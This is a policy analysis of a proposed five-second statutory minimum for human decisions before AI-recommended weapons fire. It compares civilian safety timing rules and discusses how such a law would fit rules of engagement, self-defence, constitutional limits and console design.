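Automatic mode has its own dangers. In February 1991, the Phalanx on another frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode when a missile threatened the ships around it. The battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of chaff, metal strips meant to confuse the missile's radar. The Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff, and some rounds hit the Missouri. A human check might have prevented this, but the crew would have had to make it while a real missile was in the air.

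Sometimes crews have nothing to check because the radar misses the threat. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. An Army review found that the radar had never detected the drone, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had left their bunkers about 20 minutes before the strike, after loudspeakers announced the all-clear. Several soldiers told reporters that commanders had ignored warnings about how poorly defended the port was.

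## How do civilian safety rules divide decisions between people and machines when time is short?

Civilian safety rules usually give a person time to act when the situation allows it and let a machine act alone when it doesn't. A car that drives itself on a motorway must give its driver at least ten seconds' notice to take over before it stops by itself, but it brakes immediately if a crash is imminent. ARI's proposal has the same two parts, a five-second minimum for human decisions and an exclusion for weapons that must respond faster. The civilian rules support that structure but offer little support for the five-second figure, because their times range from under a second to half an hour and govern different things.

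| Field | Time | What the time governs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping in cars | At least 10 seconds | The wait before the car starts to stop itself |
| Nuclear reactors | Often 30 minutes | The earliest moment at which designers may count on an operator |
| Collision avoidance in airliners | About 5 seconds | The longest delay the system expects before pilots follow its advice |
| Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16 | Less than 1 second left | The point at which the computer takes over |
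| US stock trading | 15 seconds, then 5 minutes | The wait before trading in a stock stops, and the length of the stop |
| ARI's proposal | At least 5 seconds | The wait before a weapon may fire |

### Ten seconds to take back the wheel

The closest match to ARI's minimum is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets vehicle standards for many countries. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car at up to 130 kilometres an hour. Drivers may use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic with a barrier.

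When an automated driving system meets something it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings, it signals the driver to take over. It must make the signal more insistent within four seconds. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and it may not begin to stop until ten seconds after the first signal. If the driver hasn't responded by then, the car slows, switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. The driver can take over at any point while it slows.

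At 130 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Stopping at the regulation's normal braking limit takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The system must therefore signal early enough for the car to stop before it reaches any event known in advance, such as a motorway exit.

There are two exceptions to the ten seconds. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary, and may swerve, without waiting for anyone. UNECE defines a collision as imminent if the car cannot avoid it by braking at less than five metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres an hour, that includes a collision with any stationary obstacle that appears less than 130 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 3.6 seconds.

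The exception therefore depends on the situation, and no car model is always exempt from the ten seconds. Under the same approach for weapons, a Phalanx gun could fire without waiting when a missile is seconds away, but would have to wait before firing at a slow boat.

The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is available to take over. The system must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warnings, it demands a takeover. As soon as it makes that demand, it also shuts off any film or game on the car's own displays. ARI's five seconds would start whether or not the officer was looking at the right screen. A statute could borrow from the car rule and start the clock only when the operator acknowledges the recommendation.

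### Where the ten seconds came from

Earlier negotiations started with much shorter times. In November 2015, Japan suggested giving drivers two to four seconds to take over from automatic steering, depending on whether the car was on a curve, changing lanes or about to crash. The proposal is on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, as *Japan proposal for ACSF automated-to-manual steering transition time requirements* (2015).

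According to GlobalAutoRegs's (2015) summary of the session, Japan had run a driving-simulator study in which members of the national delegations took part. Some of them were very drowsy, apparently from jet lag, which the German delegate thought made the test realistic. The Dutch delegate pointed out that the participants had all known something would happen, so their times were probably minimums. Industry representatives said four seconds should be sufficient, while Sweden and the Netherlands worried about the figures. The group agreed on four seconds for normal conditions, with an immediate warning in emergencies.

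Lane-keeping systems now give drivers at least ten seconds to take back control. Writing as a British transport minister, Davies (2024) explained in *Automated Vehicles Bill Committee* that this figure was informed by research in several countries on drivers who had different levels of experience and were doing other things while the car drove itself. ARI has a weaker basis for its number, since nobody appears to have run comparable tests with weapon crews.

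Even so, ten seconds may be too short. The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment with 97 people in simulators at two universities. While the car drove itself, they did things such as watching a film, doing a puzzle or drinking water. The system then asked them to take over when they felt ready and safe. They had up to 30 seconds and did not know about the ten-second rule. Many tried to take over quickly, but some needed longer than ten seconds, and even small tasks such as putting the lid back on a pen could delay them.

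Some of the quick takeovers were poor. People with a phone often took over sooner because they hadn't put it down, and they carried on with the film or game while they drove. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors. A weapon operator who presses the button as soon as the minimum decision time ends could be similarly inattentive, so response times alone would not show that operators had understood what they approved.

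People also vary widely in how quickly they take over. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Claims Journal (2017). A minimum time that suits the average operator will be too short for many others.

Britain decided against setting a fixed minimum time in its law on automated vehicles. Davies wrote that the right minimum would depend on the use, so the bill instead required enough time for the person to regain awareness and get ready. Regulators would then set the figure when they authorised each type of vehicle. Congress could do the same for weapons, but if nobody set or published the figures, the law would be as vague as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that ARI complains about.

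UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. The regulations rely more on a manufacturer's documented safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Regulators can work this way because cars produce a great deal of data every day. But air-defence crews rarely fire, so a military would have to get most of its data from exercises and simulators.

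### When reactor designers may count on an operator

Nuclear safety rules allow the most time for people to respond. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) sets how much time designers must allow before they count on an operator to act in an accident. If the plant cannot wait that long, the designers must automate the action or change the system.

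Safety analyses commonly assume that operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes of an accident. This round figure is cautious, since operators would often act sooner. Suppose a pipe breaks and the emergency pumps will empty their water tank in 45 minutes. If operators start switching the pumps to another supply after 30 minutes and need five minutes to do it, they finish at minute 35, so the designers may rely on them. If a larger break would empty the tank in 20 minutes, a machine has to make the switch.

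The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* explains that in 1978 existing plants relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. In some reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling by hand after a loss of coolant, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. The time available to operators of defensive weapons also depends on the situation.

Automation often gives operators the time they need. The 1994 edition of the standard covers accidents in which the reactor shuts itself down first, according to GlobalSpec. Operators then manage what follows. In air defence, a decoy or a change of course might similarly give operators more time, though neither is as dependable as shutting down a reactor.

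Nuclear engineers have also tried to replace rules of thumb with measurements. *Safety-related operator actions*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, combined data on similar events with an analysis of the operators' tasks. Its computer model predicted a range of times for completing an action correctly, with a probability for each. A regulator can use such a model to estimate how many crews would not finish in time, which a single average cannot show. The current standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants calculate, validate and track the time limits for manual actions.

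Unlike ARI's minimum, which would restrict operators, the thirty-minute convention restricts designers, so someone in a control room who understands the problem after two minutes can act immediately. Congress could adopt the nuclear approach alongside ARI's or in place of it. The Pentagon would then have to show in tests, before fielding a supervised weapon, that crews had enough time to find and stop a wrong engagement. If crews did not have enough time, the department could no longer describe the supervisor as a safeguard and would have to defend the weapon as one that works without effective human control.

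### Collision avoidance in airliners and fighters

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and warns pilots in two stages. According to slides from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2012), the first alert comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest and helps the pilots look for the other plane. The second comes 15 to 35 seconds before and tells them how to avoid it, for instance by climbing. Both times depend on altitude.

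The system's designers assumed that pilots would start following that instruction within about five seconds. Suppose it comes 20 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and the pilot's aircraft can climb 25 feet per second. Ignoring the moment it takes to start climbing, a pilot who responds after five seconds gains 375 feet, while one who takes ten seconds gains 250. The system aims for 300 to 700 feet of separation, so the extra five seconds could use up the margin.

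Pilots follow instructions from TCAS, an aircraft's collision avoidance system, even when they conflict with instructions from air traffic control. This is one of many emergency exceptions in civilian rules. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA warns that a delayed response could "significantly decrease or negate the protection" that TCAS gives.

ARI would require officers to take at least five seconds, while airline pilots should take no more than about five seconds. Pilots are also not supposed to use that time to judge whether the computer is right, so the aviation figure is no evidence that five seconds is enough to judge a recommendation.

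Clearer wording can save time without lengthening the decision window. The FAA notes that version 7.1 of TCAS changed the spoken instruction "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" to "Level-Off, Level-Off" to make it clearer that the pilot has to climb or descend more slowly. Similarly, a targeting display that shows "unconfirmed track" may help an officer more than one that shows only a confidence score.

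The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System leaves the pilot in charge for as long as possible and takes over when the jet is about to hit the ground. In tests, pilots didn't like to go closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so a computer that took over earlier would have interfered with their flying. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the engineers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. By then a pilot can no longer save the aircraft alone, but the computer can still roll it level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

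Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, describes how the system saved a student who had passed out in a hard turn. The student was less than four seconds from death, and his instructor could see that he would not wake in time.

The engineers had good reason to wait so long. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) found that earlier warning systems gave too many needless alarms and that pilots quickly learned to ignore them. Air Force developers ranked avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing crashes third. They tried more than 2,500 automatic recoveries on a test aircraft, with over 40 pilots.

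A defensive weapon could use the same principle. Its computer would work out the last moment at which a shot could still hit and leave the decision to the crew until then. A crew with 45 seconds would get nearly all of that time to decide, instead of five seconds. But the computer would have to act a little earlier to leave time for a second shot.

### Pauses in the stock market

US exchanges pause trading to stop sudden falls and rises in share prices. After a crash on 6 May 2010, they first introduced trading halts for individual stocks and then proposed replacing them with a system called "limit up-limit down", according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019).

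Each stock may trade only within a band around a reference price. In an example on the LULD Plan's website, a stock that closed at $25.00 has a band from $23.75 to $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid to buy rises to the top, the stock enters a limit state. Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel all the orders at that price. If they don't, the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

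Fifteen seconds is a long time for trading software, and new orders can often close a temporary gap. The five-minute pause gives people time to find out whether there is real news about the company. In 2026, the exchanges asked the SEC to extend similar protections to overnight trading.

Only unusual price movements trigger the trading pause, so most trades never wait. The equivalent for weapons would be to stop accepting the software's recommendations for a few minutes if it suddenly proposed far more targets than usual, or if two sensors disagreed about what they were tracking. This would work better for lists of ground targets than for incoming missiles. It would also address the mass approvals that requiring five seconds per target would barely slow down.

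### The assumption behind the Boeing 737 MAX

A safety rule can fail if it assumes people have more time to respond than they do. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to recognise a false activation and start correcting it within about four seconds. A slide shown at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, based on a Boeing document from June 2018, described a ten-second response as "catastrophic".

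Two of these aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, and everyone on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, took part in both investigations and published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The report found that the crews had not responded to MCAS in the way the analysis assumed. The board's chairman said the pilots had faced several alarms and alerts at once, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

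The NTSB stressed that its report did not judge the pilots' actions. It criticised the FAA's guidance, which let manufacturers assume how pilots would respond but did not clearly explain how to account for everything else happening in the cockpit. Aerospace America reports that the board's seven recommendations included testing how all the possible alerts would affect pilots, and that the board wanted this done before the aircraft flew again. Boeing had not run such tests the first time, according to the magazine.

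Congress could repeat this mistake with a decision window. If the law sets a five-second window, a contractor might point to a five-second countdown on its console as proof of human control. The Pentagon would need to test the console with ordinary crews while several things go wrong. A test with one false target on an otherwise healthy display would not have prepared anyone for the USS Gettysburg's combination of faults.

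The 737 MAX also shows a danger of automation, because Boeing's software acted on its own and the pilots had to counteract it. The F-16's computer, by contrast, lets the pilot pull harder during the recovery and gives back control when it has finished. Letting a machine act without a person is safe only if the machine is usually right and its mistakes do limited damage.

### Why firing differs from braking

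A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there usually only frightens its passengers. But stopping in fast traffic can cause a crash, so UNECE requires the car to look for the safest place to stop. A needless reactor shutdown costs the owner money, and a needless climb takes an airliner off its planned path for a while. In most of these cases, the designers know which action is safer before they know whether the alarm is real.

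Weapon crews have no such default, because the safer choice depends on what the target is, and the officer needs time to find that out. If the approaching object is an airliner, holding fire is safe and shooting kills everyone aboard. But holding fire against a missile may kill crew members, as it did on the USS Stark.

Most of the civilian actions can also be undone. A driver can take back the wheel, and an exchange can reopen trading. A crew can sometimes abort a guided interceptor in flight, but only if somebody notices the mistake within seconds.

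An enemy also adapts, unlike a hillside or a leaking pipe. An attacker who knew about a five-second delay might launch from closer range, send more missiles at once or jam the link between the officer and the weapon. Stock traders can adapt as well, but an exchange stops trading for all of them, whereas an American statute would slow only American forces.

The comparison with civilian rules is strongest when holding fire adds little risk, as with a small boat still three minutes from the ship, and weakest when software mistakes a friendly jet for a missile. A car that wrongly detects an imminent collision brakes unnecessarily, but a weapon with a similar exception for imminent threats would skip the human check because of the error that a person needed to catch.

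## How could a statutory minimum sit beneath rules of engagement?

Congress could write a five-second minimum into law, and commanders could then order longer decision windows but not shorter ones. Rules of engagement already work much like this, since a commander may tighten the rules that come from above but needs permission to loosen them. Self-defence is harder to fit in, because under the military's standing rules a commander's restrictions can't limit it. The effect of the law would also depend on whether the five seconds applied once to a whole attack or separately to each drone. A crew facing 30 drones would need five seconds to approve its shots in the first case and two and a half minutes in the second.

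### Who can overrule whom

A statute outranks every rule of engagement, so rules of engagement could add to a statutory minimum but not reduce it. Suppose an Army unit uses armed drones to hunt rocket launchers in a desert with one town in it. The drones' software recommends targets to an operator, and the commander of the theatre (the region of operations) wants more care taken near the town.

| Layer | Who can change it | What it requires in the example |
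|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states, by amendment | Divides power over the forces between Congress and the president |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Five seconds everywhere |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Department of Defense | Consoles that can display and time the window |
| Standing rules of engagement | The Secretary of Defense | Five seconds for all forces abroad |
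| Theatre rules | The theatre commander | 30 seconds within a kilometre of the town |
| Unit orders | The unit's commander | 45 seconds beside the town's hospital |

After a recommendation appears, the drone must wait at least five seconds before firing in the open desert, 30 seconds near the town and 45 seconds beside the hospital. Once the town's residents have left, the theatre commander could cut the 30 seconds to ten or drop the rule, but the statutory minimum of five seconds would still apply. The unit's commander could not make that cut, and even the Secretary would need a waiver to order three seconds.

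The 2005 Standing Rules of Engagement require each commander's rules for a mission to comply with the rules of senior commanders and with domestic law, according to the redacted copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released under the Freedom of Information Act. A new statute would therefore bind commanders even if nobody rewrote the standing rules.

The standing rules of engagement are permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless someone has restricted it. Without a statute, an operator may approve a recommendation immediately unless a commander has ordered a wait. Outsiders cannot easily check whether any commander has done so, because the Pentagon keeps much of the rules' text secret. A statutory minimum would be public, so an enemy could plan around a five-second minimum but would not necessarily know that a commander had ordered a 30-second wait.

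A commander who restricts rules that the Secretary has approved must tell the Secretary as soon as practicable, so the Secretary would soon learn of the 30-second order. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth complained about "stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticized the remark. Three months later, the head of the US command for the Middle East sent his commanders a memo reminding them of their duty to protect civilians, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). His spokesman called it a general reminder. Longer windows near civilians would depend on which of these attitudes prevailed, while the five-second statutory minimum would apply either way.

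*Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) explains that commanders are supposed to adapt the standing rules to the mission, geography and threat. The rules are therefore a good place to set the 30-second window, but a permanent minimum needs something harder to change. The directive is no more permanent than the rules. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that he expects such policies to change more often.

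The statute should refer to the use of force and not only to rules of engagement. Inside the United States, separate rules govern troops who guard bases or defend territory on land, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for military lawyers. A minimum that applied only under the rules of engagement would not cover a gun crew protecting an American air base. The Pentagon's guidance on drones near domestic sites, by contrast, deliberately avoids "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give local commanders more freedom, according to the Department of War's *Fact Sheet C-UAS Policy in the US Homeland*.

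An American statutory minimum would not bind allied forces. American troops under a multinational commander may follow that force's rules of engagement if the Secretary orders it, but they remain subject to American law. In a mixed air-defence unit, a German crew might fire at once while the American crew beside it still had to wait.

The annual defence bill is the obvious place for the minimum. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to start debate. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to add safeguards to the bill.

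### The conflict with self-defence

Under the US Department of Defense's standing rules, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation to exercise unit self-defense". Trumbull notes in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* that militaries around the world recognise this right.

A unit may defend itself against an attack (a "hostile act") or a threat of imminent force ("demonstrated hostile intent"). It may also defend other American forces nearby. Under the standing rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, so a crew may be acting in self-defence even when it still has minutes to decide.

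The *Operational Law Handbook* says that the restrictions commanders add apply only to carrying out a mission and never limit a unit's self-defence. If fighters near the town turned their launcher on the Americans, the 30-second order would no longer apply. The statutory five seconds might still apply, because the Pentagon's own instruction cannot override an act of Congress. But Congress would have to state plainly that the minimum covers self-defence, because military lawyers would probably read a statute that did not mention self-defence as leaving the right untouched.

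A simple exemption for self-defence would cover ARI's own example. The vessel on the officer's screen was supposedly ready to fire and closing on an American carrier group, which is a clear case of hostile intent. The crews that shot down the British Tornado and Iran Air 655 also believed they were defending themselves. An exemption based on the crew's belief would therefore apply to most of the mistakes in these cases.

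Colonel Gary Corn argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the standing rules of engagement have helped blur self-defence with offensive targeting. He treats service members as agents of the state, whose use of force remains subject to the state's obligations under domestic and international law. If he is right, Congress could regulate their self-defence, since it is not a private right. The standing rules already let a unit's commander limit individual self-defence by its members, so a soldier may have to hold fire on orders.

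Congress could adapt wording from the rules, which say that forces acting in self-defence should warn an opponent and give it a chance to withdraw "when time and circumstances permit". A statute could apply the five-second wait to self-defence unless waiting would leave the unit unable to stop the attack. The crew with 45 seconds to stop a slow missile would have to wait, while the crew with five would not. The statute could make the exception depend on the threat's measured speed and distance as well as the software's identification, so that a false label alone would not trigger it.

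### Whether Congress may set the minimum

Congress probably may require a delay before firing, although the Supreme Court does not appear to have decided a case about such a requirement. The Constitution lets Congress "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces" and makes the president commander in chief. Few people doubt that Congress can regulate military discipline or decide which weapons to buy, but a rule about when a crew may fire comes closer to directing a battle.

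Little v. Barreme (1804) supports ARI's position. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorised the Navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little captured the Flying Fish, a Danish ship leaving a French port. The Supreme Court held him liable for damages because the order could not make a seizure lawful when the statute had not authorised it.

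In Youngstown (1952), the other famous precedent, the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote separately that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. He added that Congress's rules for the forces may "to some unknown extent" affect even command functions.

Neither case was about combat. Little had seized a merchant ship, and Truman had seized factories at home. Supporters of presidential power can point to Ex parte Milligan (1866), in which Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in a separate opinion that Congress has broad powers over war but cannot pass laws that interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns".

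Scholars are similarly divided. In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, a two-part history published in the Harvard Law Review in 2008, David Barron and Martin Lederman found that Congress had regulated the conduct of war since the founding and that presidents rarely claimed a right to ignore such laws before the mid-twentieth century. They accept that Congress cannot give command to someone outside the president's control. A five-second wait would not do that, since every officer at a console would still answer to the president.

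John Yoo, a law professor and former Justice Department official, is among the best-known critics of this view. He argues that Congress should restrain a president mainly by withholding money and leave the conduct of war to the commander in chief. Yoo helped write a 2002 Justice Department memo on interrogation that assumed Congress cannot dictate tactical decisions on the battlefield. The department withdrew the memo in 2004, but lawyers can still make the argument about tactics.

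Much therefore depends on whether the five-second minimum counts as a general rule or a tactical order. A law ordering one destroyer to hold its fire tomorrow would look like Congress commanding the ship. A minimum that applies to all forces and leaves the choice of targets to commanders looks more like the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which limited military interrogators to the methods in an Army manual. Barron and Lederman have the stronger argument on a rule of this kind. The minimum would be harder to defend constitutionally if it kept crews from stopping an attack already under way, so the waiver and the exclusion also strengthen the case for it.

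Winning the argument might not settle the matter in practice. President George W. Bush signed the 2005 law but said he would interpret it in line with his powers as commander in chief. In September 2025, the present administration also raised "significant policy and constitutional concerns" about the Senate's defence bill in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025). When the president signed the final act in December, he objected to several sections requiring notice to Congress before certain military actions. According to the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), such duties apply only when advance notice is feasible and consistent with his constitutional powers.

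A president could sign a law setting a five-second minimum with the same reservation and tell commanders that the minimum gives way when he sees a military need. A court challenge seems unlikely. The Flying Fish case arose from a dispute over the seizure of a ship and its cargo, but the family of someone killed by an American missile abroad would have great difficulty getting a judge to hear their claim. Congress could respond by holding hearings or withholding money, which is roughly how Yoo thinks such disputes should be settled.

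### The example of nuclear weapons

American forces already work under limits that a field commander cannot lift. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. A crew cannot detonate a weapon fitted with one of these locks without a code from higher authority. A separate rule requires two trained people to be present with a nuclear weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorised act by the other.

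These limits show that a military can build a restriction into its equipment and train crews to operate under it. They are weaker evidence that Congress can impose such a restriction, because presidents and the Pentagon created most of them. Congress did set one important limit in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a civilian commission custody of nuclear weapons and let the armed forces obtain them only at the president's direction.

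The Senate committee's ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon would be another statutory limit, and members of both parties have supported the idea. The Arms Control Association notes that four lawmakers sought such a ban in 2023, including Ken Buck, a Republican, and Don Beyer, who introduced this year's House bill on autonomous weapons.

The comparison has the same weakness as the civilian ones. Not launching a nuclear weapon is nearly always the safer choice, but the same is not true of holding fire when a gun crew is under missile attack.

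### Which decisions the clock covers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes the scope of its minimum in two ways. Its April paper applies the minimum to "autonomous lethal engagement". On the Pentagon's definitions, this leaves out the officer on the destroyer because her weapon counts as semi-autonomous. ARI's later article, which tells her story, applies the minimum to "lethal decisions on people or platforms", which covers her.

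The second version fits the problem better, but it is unclear whether destroying an uncrewed boat counts as a lethal decision. The boat is a platform, but destroying it may kill nobody. The U.S. House bill instead covers AI-enabled systems but never defines them, so a contractor might argue that older software with fixed if-then rules is not AI.

A statute could instead apply whenever software has selected or recommended a target. Before a crew used potentially lethal force against that target, an operator would have to view the recommendation and its evidence for at least five seconds and then approve the recommendation. This wording would cover both the destroyer and the drone over the desert, but not a rifleman who sees an enemy and fires, because no software was involved.

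### When the five seconds start and stop

The clock could start when the software produces its recommendation, when the console displays it or when the operator acknowledges it. Acknowledgement is best because an operator who is looking at another screen would still get her full five seconds. To avoid a long delay when she is busy, the console could sound an alarm and let a second qualified operator take over.

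The clock must also start only when a specific attack on a specific target has been proposed. Otherwise, a contractor could have the software mark every ship in the area as a possible target and claim that the decision window had expired hours before anyone considered firing.

The window should end when the crew can no longer prevent the attack from starting. For a missile on a ship, that is the launch. For an armed drone that searches for half an hour, it is when the drone begins its attack on the target it has found, because nobody knew the target at take-off. If the window were counted from take-off, 25 minutes of searching could satisfy the minimum before there was any target for a person to judge.

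ARI doesn't specify whether the operator may press the approval button early. If she presses it after one second and the console holds the missile for another four, she can still change her mind, but she has already committed herself and may turn to the next recommendation. A better console would accept a refusal immediately but an approval only after five seconds. Some operators would still hover over the button until the time was up, however the rule defined the clock.

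### What silence means

The statute must also specify what happens if five seconds pass and the operator does nothing. The April paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation uses a semi-autonomous baseline, which implies that the operator must approve an engagement. But the paper also describes the five seconds as preserving "some possibility of intervention", and a right to veto would be enough for that.

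| What happens during the window | If silence means refusal | If silence means approval |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is still unsure | The weapon waits | The weapon fires |
| The operator has been hurt or has left the console | The weapon waits | The weapon fires |
| Jamming cuts the link | The weapon waits | The weapon fires, unless its designers added a stop |
| The attack is real and the operator freezes | The attack may succeed | The weapon may stop the attack |

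The last row is the best argument for a veto, but it describes a defensive emergency, and ARI would already exempt the most urgent of those. In the first three rows, a weapon that attacks unless someone objects could do so without anyone having judged the target. The minimum is supposed to prevent that outcome in the case of the drone near the town.

Silence should therefore mean refusal wherever the five-second default applies. A force that wants a veto system would have to obtain a waiver.

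### When new information arrives

A radar may update a target's position every second. If every update restarted the decision window, the crew could never fire. If no update restarted it, an operator might approve an attack on an empty road and the weapon might strike just after a school bus turned onto it.

Only changes that could alter the decision should restart the clock, such as a new identification of the target, a friendly signal from it, people appearing nearby or a switch to a more powerful weapon. A vehicle driving another 80 metres along an empty road would not restart it. The Pentagon could set the details for each weapon and test them with crews.

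In the destroyer example, suppose the vessel turns away from the carrier four seconds into the window. The console should highlight the turn and give the officer another five seconds, because the recommendation rested partly on the vessel's approach. If the software's confidence only falls from 94 to 93 percent, restarting the window would add delay without giving her anything useful to consider.

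An enemy could exploit this rule by changing signals every few seconds to prolong the wait. The statute could let the operator end a repeated wait by confirming that she has seen the change. This would prevent an endless delay but would also let a hurried operator skip the second window.

An approval should expire too. An officer who approves a shot at a missile ten miles away may have to wait several seconds for it to come into range, and her approval should last that long. But approval to fire at a vehicle should not still be valid 20 minutes later, when the vehicle has driven into a village. Any change serious enough to restart the clock should also cancel an approval already given, if the weapon has not fired.

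### One target or thirty

An attack by 30 small drones flying towards a base at 20 metres per second is a simple way to illustrate the arithmetic of group approval, although ARI would probably exclude many such attacks from the minimum.

| How the crew approves the shots | Time until the last approval | Distance the drones fly in that time | Average attention per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, one drone after another | 150 seconds | 3 km | 5 seconds |
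| Five operators, six drones each | 30 seconds | 600 m | 5 seconds |
| One operator, six groups of five | 30 seconds | 600 m | 1 second |
| One operator, one group of 30 | 5 seconds | 100 m | About 0.2 seconds |

Under the earlier assumptions, the crew has roughly 30 seconds to make decisions if a camera first detects the drones a kilometre away. In that time, a single operator could approve six shots one after another, leaving 24 drones that nobody has approved firing on.

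ARI's wording also allows decision windows to overlap. It requires five seconds between a recommendation and the engagement, so the software could issue 30 recommendations at once, and all 30 windows would close five seconds later. Each drone would formally have had its own window, but the operator would have had no more time than if the drones had been treated as a single group. A statute meant to require separate judgments has to forbid overlapping windows for the same operator.

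Letting an operator approve targets in small groups is a sensible compromise for defence against uncrewed objects such as drones. The drones in a group should be of the same type and come from the same direction, and the software should leave out any whose identification is doubtful. The operator could then approve the clear cases together and spend her remaining time on the doubtful ones. A drone that joins the group later would need its own approval.

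The same rule would be dangerous for a list of people, because an analyst who could approve 100 names as one group would have to spend only five seconds on all of them. Attacks on people or crewed vehicles should normally require a separate approval for each target. A convoy of 30 trucks might be an exception if the operator can see every truck, but one could be an ambulance, and finding it would take longer than five seconds.

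### A lock or a log

Congress could require a software lock that prevents the weapon from firing before the minimum time has passed, or it could let the weapon fire and punish people afterwards if the records show that they broke the rule. A lock would stop a violation before it could kill anyone. It would also take some pressure off the operator, since a superior pressing her to fire could not shorten the wait.

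A lock can fail in an emergency, though. If software wrongly treats an incoming missile as a crewed aircraft, the lock may keep the ship from firing in time. A fault in the timer could have the same effect. The crew would need an emergency override that requires a deliberate action and leaves a record.

People also have to understand the lock, which the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 did not, so the console should clearly show whether the lock is on.

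Some weapons would be hard to equip with a lock. An ordinary bomb dropped from an aircraft, for example, has no mechanism for recording when targeting software first recommended the target. The software could still withhold the coordinates from the aircraft until an operator had seen the evidence for five seconds and approved the target. Older weapons with separate radars and launchers might need expensive changes.

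Logs are cheaper and suit more weapons. Adding the times of display, acknowledgement, approval and firing to the targeting records in the Senate committee's draft would be a small change. MeriTalk reports that the House's defence bill would create a programme to track AI incidents across the department. That programme could record repeated violations.

These records could also show whether the minimum does any good, whereas a lock without a log would show only that nobody fired early. If an office approves 1,000 recommendations and 900 of the approvals arrive between 5.0 and 5.3 seconds, operators are probably just waiting for the button to light up. If the times range from six seconds to two minutes and operators refuse some recommendations, they are more likely to be checking.

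Military law punishes service members who disobey a lawful general order or regulation, so to make the minimum enforceable through discipline, the Pentagon should turn the statute into a regulation that tells crews exactly what to do. Even then, a commander may be reluctant to punish an operator who fired after three seconds and saved the ship, though the same act might lead to a court-martial if the operator hit an airliner.

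New weapons that attack people or crewed vehicles should have both a lock and a log, because their operators usually have time to wait and a mistake may kill someone who posed no threat. For older systems and separate targeting software, Congress could start with logs and add locks where the logs show that operators keep firing early.

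## Who should be able to waive the minimum, and on what terms?

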